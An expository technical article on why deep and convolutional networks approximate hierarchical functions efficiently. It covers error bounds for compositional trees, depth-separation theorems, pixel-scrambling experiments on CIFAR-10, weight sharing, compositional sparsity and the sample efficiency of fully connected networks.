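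Take a function h(h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>) and replace h, h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> by networks P, P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub>, each accurate to within η. Write t for the pair of exact inputs that h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> produce, and s for the approximate pair from P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub>. The triangle inequality splits the total error in two:

```
|h(t) - P(s)|  ≤  |h(t) - h(s)|  +  |h(s) - P(s)|
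```

The last term compares h with P at the same point, so it is at most η. The term before it compares h with itself at two nearby points. Here the proof uses Lipschitz continuity, which means that the output of h can change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. In the class above, the slopes of h add up to at most 1, so an error of η in both inputs moves the output by at most η. The total is at most 2η. (Mhaskar and Poggio (2016), in *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*, settle for the looser bound 3cη, where c is a constant.)

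Each further level can add another η of error, so the error at the top of the tree is at most 3η with eight variables and 6η with 64. To keep the total error within η, each node must be three times more accurate in the smaller tree and six times more accurate in the larger one. At m = 2, this raises the number of units from 70 to 210 and from 630 to 3,780, an increase that the theorem includes in its constant.

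The bound on the slopes matters more, because if each node could double an error in its inputs, the errors from the six levels would add up to η(1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 63η.

This argument works only if each P is accurate everywhere. P receives its inputs from P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub>, whose outputs differ slightly from those of h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>. If P were accurate only on average over the outputs of h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>, it might be far off at the points it receives. Mhaskar and Poggio (2019), in *Function approximation by deep networks*, conclude that average squared error, the usual measure in machine learning, does not suit this theory, because the inputs to the exact and approximate nodes are distributed differently.

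### A polynomial with 39 units

Poggio and colleagues use a polynomial in x and y to illustrate how depth can reduce the number of units a network needs. The polynomial is a nine-term sum, with no power of x or y above 2, and the whole sum is raised to the power 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Multiplied out, it has degree 2,048 in each variable. A deep network can compute the nine-term sum and then square the result ten times. They count nine units for the sum and three for each squaring, for a total of 39 units in 11 layers.

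Three smooth units are enough for a square because of a standard way to estimate a second derivative. If σ is the nonlinearity, b a point where σ curves, and w a small weight, then

x² ≈ [σ(b + wx) − 2σ(b) + σ(b − wx)] / (w² σ″(b))

The approximation becomes arbitrarily accurate as w shrinks, but the output weights grow like 1/w². At w = 0.01, they are around 10,000 divided by σ″(b). The count of 39 units does not bound the size of the weights.

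Poggio and colleagues give 2<sup>11</sup> + 1 = 2,049 units for a shallow network, but they count units differently for the deep one. There, they get nine units for the inner expression by allowing one for every possible term in two variables, (2 + 1)² = 9. The same rule gives (2,048 + 1)² = 4,198,401 units for the expanded polynomial. Each total describes one way to build the shallow network, and another construction might need fewer units. Poggio and colleagues write that no formal proof rules out a good shallow approximation of a similar polynomial in four variables.

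Composition can help even when the number of variables is small. The function |x² − y²| has a corner, so the bound that applies is the general one for functions of two variables with limited slope, which is of order η<sup>−2</sup> units. But the function is a smooth polynomial followed by the absolute value, which takes only one variable. A network with two hidden layers that follows these steps needs only order η<sup>−1</sup> units, or 100 instead of 10,000 at η = 0.01.

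### Locality, weight sharing and larger graphs

The tree theorem allows the constituent functions to all be different. A convolutional network with shared weights corresponds to the special case where every node on a level computes the same function. Poggio and colleagues therefore attribute the exponential gain to locality rather than weight sharing.

A tree with 64 variables has 63 nodes on six levels, so sharing one function across each level reduces the number of separate node functions from 63 to six. At ten units per node, that leaves 60 sets of weights instead of 630. Sharing helps, but much less than locality, which had already reduced the count from 10<sup>32</sup> to 630.

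Poggio and colleagues also trained small networks on CIFAR-10. Five-layer networks with local filters clearly beat fully connected networks with two and five layers, whether or not the filters shared weights. *When and Why Are Deep Networks Better than Shallow Ones?* (Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio, 2017) describes the shared and unshared versions as performing similarly. But the 20-layer network of Pogodin and colleagues lost accuracy without weight sharing, so sharing can matter in practice without changing the exponent in the theorem.

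The network's graph also doesn't have to match the function's graph exactly. It only has to contain it, since training can in principle set the surplus weights to zero. A deep fully connected network with enough units contains the tree, so the theorem covers it too. The price is more weights, shown here for m = 2 and η = 0.1, again ignoring constants:

| Network | Parameters, 8 variables | Parameters, 64 variables |
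|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 100,000 | 6.6 × 10<sup>33</sup> |
| Tree | 280 | 2,520 |
| Deep fully connected, containing the tree | 1,400 | 89,320 |

The deep fully connected network for eight variables has hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 units, the same 70 units as the tree. It has five times as many parameters as the tree, and about a seventieth as many as the shallow network. The theorem therefore shows a much larger difference between deep and shallow networks than between convolutional and fully connected ones. For the experiment of Kunhardt and colleagues, the theory gives no reason to expect a 50-layer fully connected network to lack the units for hierarchical functions. It doesn't show whether training would find the right weights among so many, which is a question about learning.

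Containment also holds in the other direction. Mhaskar and colleagues describe a result by Ding-Xuan Zhou that a sufficiently deep convolutional network can approximate any shallow network. The idea is to treat a filter's weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. Applying one filter after another multiplies their polynomials, and every real polynomial factors into real polynomials of degree one or two. A chain of filters with at most three weights each can therefore reproduce a filter as long as the whole input, the kind a fully connected unit uses.

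### Do shallow networks really need so many units?

The numbers 10<sup>32</sup> and 630 apply to different classes of function. The first is for all smooth functions of 64 variables, and the second is only for those built as a tree. Poggio and colleagues call the shallow rate the best possible, which is true for the larger class under a condition discussed below. Some smooth function is therefore as hard as the rate indicates, but that function might not be hierarchical.

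Some hierarchical functions are easy for shallow networks. Let f be a smooth function g of the average of its n variables. A tree can compute f if every lower node averages its two inputs and the top node averages its own and then applies g. A shallow network can give all its units equal weights on every variable, so that each unit receives only the average. This leaves a problem in one variable, which needs order η<sup>−1/m</sup> units. With m = 2 and η = 0.1, that is about three units for either 8 or 64 variables.

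Poggio and colleagues acknowledge that addition gives depth no advantage and treat multiplication as the important case. They write that it "seems natural to assume" an exponential lower bound for shallow networks on hierarchical functions in general, since a shallow network has no general way to exploit the hierarchy. Their theorem for general graphs describes the shallow network's size as exponential in n, but the proof gives only an upper bound. Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016) had already raised the possibility in *Learning Functions* that the hard function behind the optimal rate is "unreasonably pathological", and said they could not settle the matter for ordinary networks.

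The same optimality argument also cannot be applied to the smaller class of tree functions. It limits every approximation method that satisfies its condition, including deep networks, which can approximate tree functions with few units. A proof that tree functions are hard for shallow networks must therefore use a property specific to shallow networks.

The condition is that the parameters depend continuously on f, so a slight change in f changes the weights only slightly. Weights found by gradient descent need not meet this condition, and dropping it greatly reduces the advantage of the deep network. Mhaskar and Poggio (2019) consider ReLU networks and a tree with 1,024 variables. With the condition, the shallow error falls like N<sup>−1/512</sup>, so halving it takes 2<sup>512</sup>, or about 10<sup>154</sup>, times as many units. The deep error falls like N<sup>−1</sup>, so halving it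 takes twice as many. Without the condition, the rates become about N<sup>−0.5</sup> and N<sup>−1.25</sup>, so halving the error takes about four times as many units in the shallow network and 1.7 times as many in the deep one.

These rates hold for a special class of functions, which Mhaskar and Poggio define through an unusual kind of derivative. In their 2026 survey, Mhaskar and colleagues warn that results of this type prove only that good weights exist, and that the curse of dimensionality may be hidden in the definition of the class. Even so, the example shows that the enormous ratio is partly due to the continuity condition.

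### The theorem that was meant to close the gap

Poggio and colleagues present their Theorem 5 as providing a class of compositional functions on which shallow networks do worse than deep ones, but neither of the theorem's two versions provides such a class.

Both concern functions of the form f<sub>2</sub>(f<sub>1</sub>(x)), where f<sub>1</sub> takes all n variables and returns one number, and f<sub>2</sub> takes that number. In the memo that Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017) released in February, the worst shallow error is at least about 2<sup>−N/(n−1)</sup> and the worst deep error at most about N<sup>−4/n</sup>. (Rounding brackets in the printed formula would, taken literally, make the shallow bound equal to 1, but the proof yields the shrinking bound.)

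The argument separates shallow from deep networks only if the lower bound on a shallow network's error stays above the upper bound on a deep network's error. The shallow bound instead falls below the deep one, because it shrinks exponentially in N while the deep bound shrinks only polynomially. With n = 8 and N = 70, ignoring constants, the shallow error is at least about 0.001 and the deep error is at most about 0.12, so the shallow network could be a hundred times more accurate without violating either bound.

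In the journal version of October 2017, Poggio and colleagues replaced the shrinking bound with a constant, so the worst shallow error never falls below some fixed value however many units the network has. This would separate deep networks from shallow ones, but it conflicts with their Theorem 1. The definition of the class limits only the fourth derivative of f<sub>2</sub>. Read literally, the class therefore contains arbitrarily large multiples of the cube of f<sub>1</sub>, and neither kind of network has a finite worst error. If the lower derivatives of f<sub>2</sub> are also bounded, as the deep bound requires, the composed functions are smooth functions of n variables. Theorem 1 then gives shallow networks an error of order N<sup>−4/n</sup>, which shrinks to zero at the same rate claimed for deep ones. This is expected, because f<sub>1</sub> takes all n variables at once, so the composition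 has no locality to exploit.

Both versions of the proof contain the same mistake. For each N, the proof uses a test function that is zero outside a ball of radius 4<sup>−N</sup>. Squeezing a bump into a ball this small multiplies its fourth derivatives by 256<sup>N</sup>, about 10<sup>24</sup> for N = 10. The class requires bounded derivatives, so the test functions do not belong to it.

The memo also claims that deep networks can represent the parity function with exponentially fewer units than shallow ones. Parity records whether an odd or even number of inputs are on. The claim is based on a theorem by Johan Håstad about circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which need exponentially many gates to compute parity if their depth is fixed. But a neural unit can add up its inputs, which an AND or OR gate cannot. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*,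 give a shallow network that computes the parity of n inputs with only n + 1 units. Unit i switches on when at least i inputs are on, and the output adds the units with alternating signs, starting with plus. The sum is 1 if an odd number of inputs are on and 0 otherwise.

The journal version states that a shallow network needs on the order of 2<sup>n</sup> units to compute the product x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>…x<sub>n</sub> over the whole range from −1 to 1. It cites a published proof for smooth nonlinearities and, again, Håstad. The parity network undermines the argument from Håstad but not the published proof. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, also prove that certain polynomials are exponentially easier for deep networks than for shallow ones. The 2<sup>n</sup> figure is for getting arbitrarily close to the product, and doesn't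 establish how many units a shallow network needs for a fixed accuracy such as 0.1.

### Separations that hold

Matus Telgarsky proved that some functions need depth by repeatedly applying a tent-shaped function to its own output. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, and two ReLU units can compute it. Each further application doubles the number of tents, so ten applications use 20 units and produce a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. A shallow ReLU network with a single input and N units has at most N + 1 straight pieces, so it needs 1,023 units to match the zigzag exactly.

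Requiring a network only to approximate the zigzag does not help much. A network that crosses the level ½ far less often than the zigzag must stay on one side of that level while the zigzag crosses it many times, so it is on the wrong side about half the time. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) summarizes the result for classification: a deep network with at most two units in each of 2k layers makes no errors, while any shallow network with fewer than exponentially many units in k has a constant error rate.

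Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended this to networks of any depth. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2<sup>k</sup> units approximates with an average error of at least 1/64. At k = 10, the theorem does not show that the deep network needs fewer units, because it has 3,012 and the shallower networks are limited to 1,024. At k = 20, it does, because the deep network has 24,012 units and the limit is 1,048,576. A similar limit applies to convolutional networks with ReLUs and max pooling, so small filters do not make up for missing depth.

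The zigzag is hierarchical because it is a chain of functions of one variable. But its slope doubles with every round and reaches 1,024 after ten, so the tree theorem, which covers only functions with slopes of at most 1, does not apply to it.

Eldan and Shamir prove a separation between networks with one hidden layer and networks with two, using much gentler functions. Their function depends approximately only on the input's distance from the origin. A fully connected network with two hidden layers and a width of order n<sup>19/4</sup> can compute it. The first layer squares each variable, the sum of the squares gives the squared distance, and the second layer applies a function of one variable to that sum. A network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error above a fixed constant unless its width is at least exponential in n, no matter how large its weights are.

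The proof uses the Fourier transform, which describes a function by the waves that compose it. The output of a single unit varies in only one direction, so its waves all lie along one line. Eldan and Shamir weight the inputs by a suitable probability distribution, which thickens each line into a tube. In high dimensions, a tube covers an exponentially small share of all directions far from the origin. The target function's waves spread evenly over those directions, so covering enough of them takes exponentially many units.

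This result supports the second half of the hierarchical argument. Functions that square each variable, add the results in pairs and apply a final function have a tree structure, and a shallow network provably needs exponentially many units for some of them. However, the result doesn't fully match the tree theorem, because the slope of the constructed function may grow polynomially with n. Polynomial growth can still be large. For 64 variables, n<sup>19/4</sup> is about 380 million.

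Safran and Shamir give a simpler example in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016), the function that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. Eldan and Shamir's function is a combination of roughly n² such functions. If shallow networks of modest width could approximate every ball well enough, combining those networks would approximate Eldan and Shamir's function too, which is impossible. Some balls must therefore be hard to approximate, but the argument shows this only for a squared error of order 1/n<sup>4</sup>, because the errors of the n² pieces add up.

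Depth also helps ReLU networks for a reason unrelated to the number of variables. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, so it needs many pieces to follow a curve. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) reports another result by Safran and Shamir. For sufficiently curved smooth functions, the required number of weights grows like a power of 1/η at fixed depth, but only like a power of log(1/η) if depth can also grow. This holds whether or not the functions are hierarchical.

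Separations between greater fixed depths are harder to prove. In *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020), Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed that proving them for ReLU networks beyond depth four would also settle long-open problems about Boolean circuits, and would run into the "natural proofs" barrier, a known limit on the usual methods for attacking those problems. Telgarsky's exponential gaps avoid this obstacle because the depth of the larger network grows with the gap.

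### What counts as hierarchical

Being built from functions of few variables is by itself no restriction at all. By a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which Mhaskar and colleagues quote in their 2026 survey, every continuous function of n variables is exactly equal to a combination of functions of one variable:

f(x) = Σ<sub>k=1…2n+1</sub> g( Σ<sub>j=1…n</sub> λ<sub>j</sub> φ<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>) )

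The tree theorem avoids the curse of dimensionality only for functions that break down into constituents that are both local and smooth. If local constituents were enough, no continuous function would suffer from the curse. Requiring smoothness excludes some functions, because Anatoli Vitushkin proved that, for every m, some functions with m continuous derivatives cannot be represented by functions of fewer variables that also have m continuous derivatives.

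The same function can also have several graphs. Over a suitable range, arctan x − arctan y equals arctan((x − y)/(1 + xy)). The first form applies arctan to each variable and then subtracts, while the second combines the variables before applying arctan. Mhaskar and colleagues therefore consider it more reasonable to ask whether a function fits a particular graph than whether it is compositional, a question they consider meaningless. A poor choice of graph can make a deep network worse than a shallow one. If a function of three variables passes through a node with five inputs, the bound for that node at m = 2 and η = 0.1 is 316 units, compared with 32 for three inputs.

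The number of inputs per node is a serious problem for images, since a 3×3 filter on a colour image takes 27 numbers. For one such node, again with m = 2 and η = 0.1, the theorem's bound is 10<sup>13.5</sup>, or about 30 trillion units. With m = 27, it would be ten units. For filters of realistic size, the theorem guarantees a small network only if the constituent functions are very smooth or each depends on far fewer numbers than its filter covers.

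## Are image tasks hierarchical in the sense the theorems need?

The tree theorem can explain the success of convolutional networks on images only if the function from pixels to labels breaks down into small, smooth constituent functions. Nobody has proved that it does. Poggio and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it is unclear why practical problems should belong to this class of functions, and called the arguments from physics and from the brain "not (yet) rigorous". Later experiments show that convolutional networks recognize objects better when neighbouring pixels stay together. This supports the locality assumption but leaves hierarchy and smoothness largely untested.

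The physical argument is that many natural processes consist of interactions between neighbours at a series of scales, and that objects have parts, which have smaller parts. A network might then be able to answer questions about pictures of such a world in local steps. Poggio and colleagues found this unsatisfactory because local rules, applied repeatedly, can imitate any physical process. One example of such rules is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid responds only to its neighbours. A local description is therefore weak evidence that a process is simple.

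They preferred a conjecture about the brain. No neuron can collect signals from a whole image, so the brain had to evolve local algorithms. The questions people find natural to ask about images may be the ones such algorithms can answer.

They also warn that calling an image compositional is misleading. In their theory, only a function can be compositional, and two functions of the same image can have different graphs. Detecting a dog in a photograph and computing the photograph's average colour are separate cases, so the assumption needs testing for each task.

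### Scrambled photographs

Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, did this for three tasks by rearranging the pixels of CIFAR-10 images. Each rearrangement was fixed, so if it sent pixel 1 to position 32 in one image, it did so in every training and test image. The scrambling destroyed no information, because anyone who knew the rearrangement could reverse it.

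The ten settings were no scrambling, full scrambling, and four intermediate levels in each of two directions. Top-down scrambling starts by moving large blocks without changing their contents. Bottom-up scrambling starts by shuffling pixels within small blocks, which preserves the coarse picture.

Deza and colleagues compared five networks:

- VGG11, a deep convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers
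- a shallow fully connected network with 10,000 hidden units
- Wide-Net, a two-layer fully connected network with as many parameters as VGG11
- Deep-Net, a seven-layer fully connected network, also with as many parameters as VGG11
- ThreeConvNet, a three-layer convolutional network with only about 6,000 parameters.

They trained each network five times per setting, using the same five sets of starting weights for all ten settings. They plot the accuracies but don't list the numbers, so the results are best read as rankings.

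On ordinary photographs, VGG11 recognized objects better than all three fully connected networks. Its lead over Wide-Net and Deep-Net shrank as scrambling increased, and at full scrambling VGG11 did no better than those two. ThreeConvNet roughly matched the fully connected networks on ordinary photographs, even though the shallow fully connected network has about 31 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as ThreeConvNet.

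Scrambling the pixels did not affect the fully connected networks, and could not have, because it only reorders the columns of the first weight matrix. The starting weights are random, so every reordering is equally likely, and training should go just as well as on ordinary images. The flat curves are a useful check on the experiment but not a discovery about object recognition.

### What scrambling changes

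It is tempting to say that scrambling destroys the hierarchical structure of the task. But it only relabels the inputs. Take the tree function of eight variables from the approximation theorem and swap the values at positions 2 and 7. If z is the scrambled input, the first step changes as follows:

```
before:   u1 = g1(x1, x2)   u4 = g4(x7, x8)
after:    u1 = g1(z1, z7)   u4 = g4(z2, z8)
```

The other five constituent functions are unchanged. The scrambled function still has seven constituents, each with two inputs and as smooth as before. It is still hierarchically local, because the definition limits how many inputs a node has and does not require them to be neighbours. The theorem still guarantees a deep network of the same size, provided its connections follow the new graph.

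Scrambling destroys the match between the function's graph and the network's. A network that combines neighbouring pairs sends positions 1 and 7 to different nodes, and the two branches meet only at the top. In the idealized tree, each node passes on a single number, so x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> can no longer reach the top separately along with the other values needed there. A practical convolutional network has many channels, so it can carry separate values upwards and still represent many scrambled functions, but its small filters no longer help. This may be why VGG11 fell to the level of the fully connected networks and no further.

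The experiment therefore tests whether a network learns better when its filters cover pixels that belong together, and for object recognition it does. But scrambling also undermines weight sharing, because the same edge in two corners of the photograph becomes two unrelated patterns of pixels. VGG11 could have lost accuracy for either reason.

Deza and colleagues also write that object recognition benefits "exponentially" from convolution, but their experiment cannot show this. To measure such a gain, they would have to find the smallest network of each kind that reaches a given accuracy at each of several image sizes. They used one image size and one version of each network.

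Their training curves suggest that the gap has little to do with a shortage of units. In a further test, they repainted the photographs in the textures of paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The fully connected networks fitted these training images better and faster than ThreeConvNet did, but ThreeConvNet was more accurate on the test images. The fully connected networks' problem was therefore poor generalization, which the tree theorem does not deal with.

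### Texture and average colour

For the texture task, Deza and colleagues coloured random noise to match each photograph and used a style-transfer program to turn it into a texture. The networks had to name the class of the original photograph. Texture models usually describe an image by products of pairs of local features, and a classifier then needs only one further step. Deza and colleagues therefore count texture as a single-level hierarchy and rank it below object recognition.

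Both convolutional networks did somewhat better than the fully connected ones, and the tiny ThreeConvNet did best. Deza and colleagues suggest that it overfitted less, or that its 5×5 filters worked better than VGG11's 3×3 filters.

Scrambling the pixels made almost no difference to any network, which is odd if the convolutional networks did better because of local structure. The networks may have relied mainly on colour. Each texture takes its colours from a photograph, and rearranging the pixels does not change them. If so, weight sharing would help even on scrambled images, because a shared filter can collect colour statistics from every position.

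In the third task, the networks estimated the average red, green and blue values of a photograph. Wide-Net had the lowest error and Deep-Net had the highest. The shallow fully connected network had a lower error than VGG11, but as scrambling increased, VGG11's error fell to about that of the shallow network.

Deza and colleagues treat average colour as a global function with no hierarchy and regard these results as agreeing with the theory. But a tree can also compute an average. The theorem implies only that depth brings no advantage here, not that depth or convolution does harm, so VGG11's higher error must come from training. Scrambling may have helped because it puts distant pixels, which resemble each other less than neighbours do, in the same small patch. Each patch is then close to a random sample of the whole image, so its average is a fair estimate of the image's average colour.

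The mild effect of scrambling shows that the networks gained little from having neighbouring pixels together. The paper's abstract concludes from this that texture and colour are not hierarchically local, but that does not follow, because a function can be hierarchically local even if networks gain nothing from having neighbouring pixels together.

### Locality with and without weight sharing

In 2017, Poggio and colleagues tried to separate the effects of locality and weight sharing directly. They trained two five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with shared filters and one with separate filters at each position. Each had four layers of 3×3 filters, with 16, 32, 64 and 128 channels, followed by a fully connected layer that produced the class scores. The filters moved two pixels at a time, so each of the four layers roughly halved the height and width of its input. For comparison, they also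 trained fully connected networks with two and five layers and 512 units in each hidden layer.

Without padding at the borders, these settings give the following numbers of weights:

| Network | Weights |
|---|---|
| Local filters, shared | 98,480 |
| Local filters, not shared | 563,888 |
| Fully connected, two layers | 1,577,984 |
| Fully connected, five layers | 2,364,416 |

Both networks with local filters beat both fully connected ones. This is convincing evidence that locality helps, since the convolutional network had only a sixteenth as many weights as the smaller fully connected network.

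The comparison is much less informative about weight sharing, because about three quarters of the convolutional network's filter weights were in a layer that was the same in both networks. The four filter layers produce grids of 15×15, 7×7, 3×3 and 1×1 positions. The last layer applies its filters at a single position, so it has no sharing to remove, and it holds 73,728 of the 97,200 filter weights.

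The training images may also have made up for the missing symmetry. Poggio and colleagues trained on randomly shifted and mirrored copies, from which a network without shared filters can learn that position does not matter. Pogodin and colleagues later found that, without such copies, locally connected networks did much worse than convolutional ones. Training on 16 altered versions of each image helped much less than weight sharing did.

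A procedure that periodically makes the separate filters alike worked better. On ImageNet, a locally connected network that did this every ten training steps reached 59.3% accuracy, 4.2 percentage points below its convolutional counterpart. Weight sharing therefore matters for accuracy, but a network can get most of the benefit by sharing only occasionally.

This is compatible with the claim that weight sharing does not help exponentially. Mori and Weber analysed a model in which a convolutional network supplies the labels and a second network learns to reproduce them. If the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated, a convolutional learner follows the same course as a locally connected one, but faster by a factor of exactly the number of positions. Correlations between positions, which natural images have, can reduce this advantage. On other tasks, such as detecting short patterns,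 sharing brings no benefit at all (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020, *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*).

### How much hierarchy does recognition need?

Even if locality is what matters, recognition may not need many levels of it. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a bag-of-local-features model, which processes each patch of a photograph separately and adds up the evidence without using the patches' positions. The model did surprisingly well on ImageNet. Deza and colleagues cite the work as showing that objects can still be recognized from local structure after the larger arrangement is gone, although the patches have to be large.

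A model of this kind has the form

f(x) = Σ<sub>p</sub> g(patch p)

where the same function g scores every patch. Above the level of the patch there is only addition, which gives depth no advantage. If such a function can recognize most objects, the upper part of the supposed hierarchy, in which parts form wholes, is not needed for much of the task.

The tree theorem would still need a hierarchy inside the patch. A patch of 9×9 colour pixels contains 243 numbers. If g were a generic function with two derivatives, the theorem's bound at an accuracy of 0.1 would be 10<sup>121.5</sup> units. The theorem can explain why a small network is enough only if g breaks down into smaller functions or is extremely smooth. Success with large patches doesn't show which of these is true.

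Research on texture bias suggests the same. Robert Geirhos and co-authors found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture more than by shape, so the function such a network learns may have fewer levels than what people mean by recognizing an object. Deza and colleagues saw hints of this when they trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on scrambled ones. They infer from how accuracy fell under bottom-up scrambling that fully connected networks rely on coarse structure and convolutional ones on local features.

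But texture cannot fully explain the advantage of convolution. On the photographs repainted in the textures of paintings, VGG11 kept its lead and ThreeConvNet beat every fully connected network. Deza and colleagues also cite work showing that suitable data augmentation can overcome the bias towards texture. So local filters also help with shape, but none of these experiments shows how many levels of hierarchy a network needs to recognize shape.

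### A theorem that covers almost everything

Poggio and various co-authors have since moved to a more general idea, compositional sparsity. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, define a function of d variables as compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many constituent functions, each of which depends on no more than a fixed number of variables. ("Polynomially many" means that the number grows no faster than some power of d.)

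They then state that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, though a function of real variables must also have limited slope. "Efficiently computable" means that a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can compute the function in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input. If this is right, showing that a computer can perform image tasks efficiently is enough to show that they are compositional, without arguments from physics or the brain.

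*Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) proves the theorem by turning the Turing machine into a circuit of logic gates. The machine's run can be recorded as a table with one row for the tape after each step. Each entry gives what a cell holds, whether the machine is there and, if so, its state. The machine changes only the cell it is reading and then moves at most one cell along, so each entry is a function of three entries in the row above, those for the same cell and its two neighbours. A machine that runs for T steps can reach only about T cells, so the table has about T² entries.

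A standard construction uses fewer gates, on the order of T log T. Some of these gates may have many inputs, but a tree of two-input gates can replace each one. For example, an AND gate with 12 inputs becomes 11 two-input gates on four levels. The resulting circuit has polynomially many two-input gates, and its wiring diagram is the graph the definition requires.

A function of 1,000 bits that takes a million steps to compute needs about 20 million gates, ignoring constants, while a complete table of its values would have 2<sup>1000</sup> rows, or about 10<sup>301</sup>.

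*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) extends the argument from circuits to neural networks. The construction rounds every input to n bits and every output to m bits, builds a circuit in which each gate has at most three inputs, and replaces each gate with a small neural network. For example, the ReLU unit max(0, x + y − 1) is an exact AND gate when x and y are each 0 or 1, so errors need not build up from level to level as they can in the tree. The resulting network has size and depth polynomial in n + m and an error of at most 2<sup>−m</sup>. Rounding the input adds at most L × 2<sup>−n</sup> to the error for a function whose output changes at most L times as fast as its input.

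The definition is broad because it does not require the constituent functions to be smooth. If adding two numbers counts as a constituent, the Kolmogorov–Arnold formula builds any continuous function of d variables from 4d(d + 1) constituents with at most two inputs each, or 288 for eight variables. Taken literally, the definition therefore includes every continuous function, even those that cannot be computed efficiently. However, Poggio and Fraser limit the slopes of the constituents when they apply the approximation theorem.

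The terms "polynomially many" and "fixed number" also have meaning only for a family of functions with more and more inputs, not for a single function. Poggio and Fraser give the example of detecting a car in larger and larger images. All CIFAR-10 images are the same size, so no experiment on that dataset alone could show whether object recognition is compositionally sparse.

### Does the theorem still favour convolution?

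The obvious objection is that membership in such a broad class implies nothing specific about images or convolution. Sorting a list, multiplying two numbers and encrypting a message are all efficiently computable, but none involves neighbouring pixels. Poggio and colleagues noted the weakness of a similar idea in 2017. They pointed out that compositions of functions of a few variables can approximate any function, and that this generic compositionality does not guarantee good approximation by deep networks.

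In *A Perspective*, Poggio (2026) accepts that the class is broad. He argues that every function an AI model computes must be compositionally sparse because the model runs on a digital computer, even if the structure is not visible in the trained network. The class therefore also includes the function computed by a fully connected network with one hidden layer.

Compositional sparsity cannot explain why, in the scrambling experiment, VGG11 has an advantage over fully connected networks of its size on ordinary photographs but not on scrambled ones. Recognizing objects is a compositionally sparse function in both cases. If a computer can do it efficiently with ordinary photographs, it can do it efficiently with scrambled ones by first putting the pixels back.

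Poggio and Fraser reply that a function usually has several sparse graphs, and that a deep network avoids the curse of dimensionality only if its connections match one of them. They suggest that finding such a graph is perhaps the main challenge in machine learning. In their view, the designer of a convolutional network already knows the graph and builds it in, while transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, may learn it during training. Danhofer and colleagues likewise credit the small filters of convolutional networks, rather than their invariance to shifts, with providing the right structure. They leave open whether gradient descent can find a sparse graph without such built-in structure, and which one it would find. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some sparse functions are infeasible to learn from examples.

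The reply answers the objection in principle, but it reopens the question of whether image tasks are hierarchical in the sense the theorems need, which the general theorem seemed to settle. That theorem guarantees that some sparse graph exists for recognizing objects, but the graph in the proof follows the steps of a Turing machine, and nothing there connects it to patches of an image. Saying that the graph is already known for convolutional networks means assuming that image tasks break down into small functions of neighbouring pixels. The best evidence for this assumption still comes from experiments with scrambled images and with networks that have local filters, and it concerns which pixels belong together. Nobody in this line of work has measured how smooth the constituent functions of an image task are, or how many inputs each one needs, and the size of the network in the tree theorem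 depends on both.

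## Can a fully connected network learn what a convolutional one has built in?

A wide enough fully connected network can represent any function that a convolutional network can, so the advantage of convolution must come from which functions training finds. Having fewer weights does not explain this advantage. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using two, four and six layers and various widths, and the convolutional networks were clearly more accurate whatever the number of weights.

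Proving that a fully connected network needs more examples than a convolutional one is difficult. An unrestricted training method could set most of the weights to zero, copy the rest from position to position, and so train a convolutional network inside the fully connected one. A proof therefore has to rely on some property of the training methods used in practice.

### Training on rotated images

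*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses a symmetry of gradient descent. The symmetry involves multiplying every training and test image, treated as a list of pixel values, by the same orthogonal matrix U, which preserves all lengths and angles. This rotates the list as a point in space, not the picture itself. Each new value is generally a mixture of all the old ones, so the result looks like noise. Shuffling the pixels is a special case.

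Suppose training on the original images starts with first-layer weights W, and training on the rotated images starts with WUᵀ. Since WUᵀUx = Wx, every later layer receives the same numbers in both cases. The gradient for each first-layer unit is a weighted sum of the training images, so it rotates with them, and after every step the two sets of weights still differ only by Uᵀ. If the starting weights are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution centred on zero, WUᵀ is exactly as likely a start as W. A network trained on the rotated images is therefore as likely to give any particular answer for a rotated test image as a network trained on the original images is for the unrotated one. This holds at any depth and width, and with momentum, an ℓ2 penalty on the weights or a changing learning rate.

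Before training, a fully connected network treats every ordering of the pixels the same way, so it can learn which pixels are neighbours only from the statistics of the images. A convolutional network lacks this symmetry because its filters are tied to the pixel grid.

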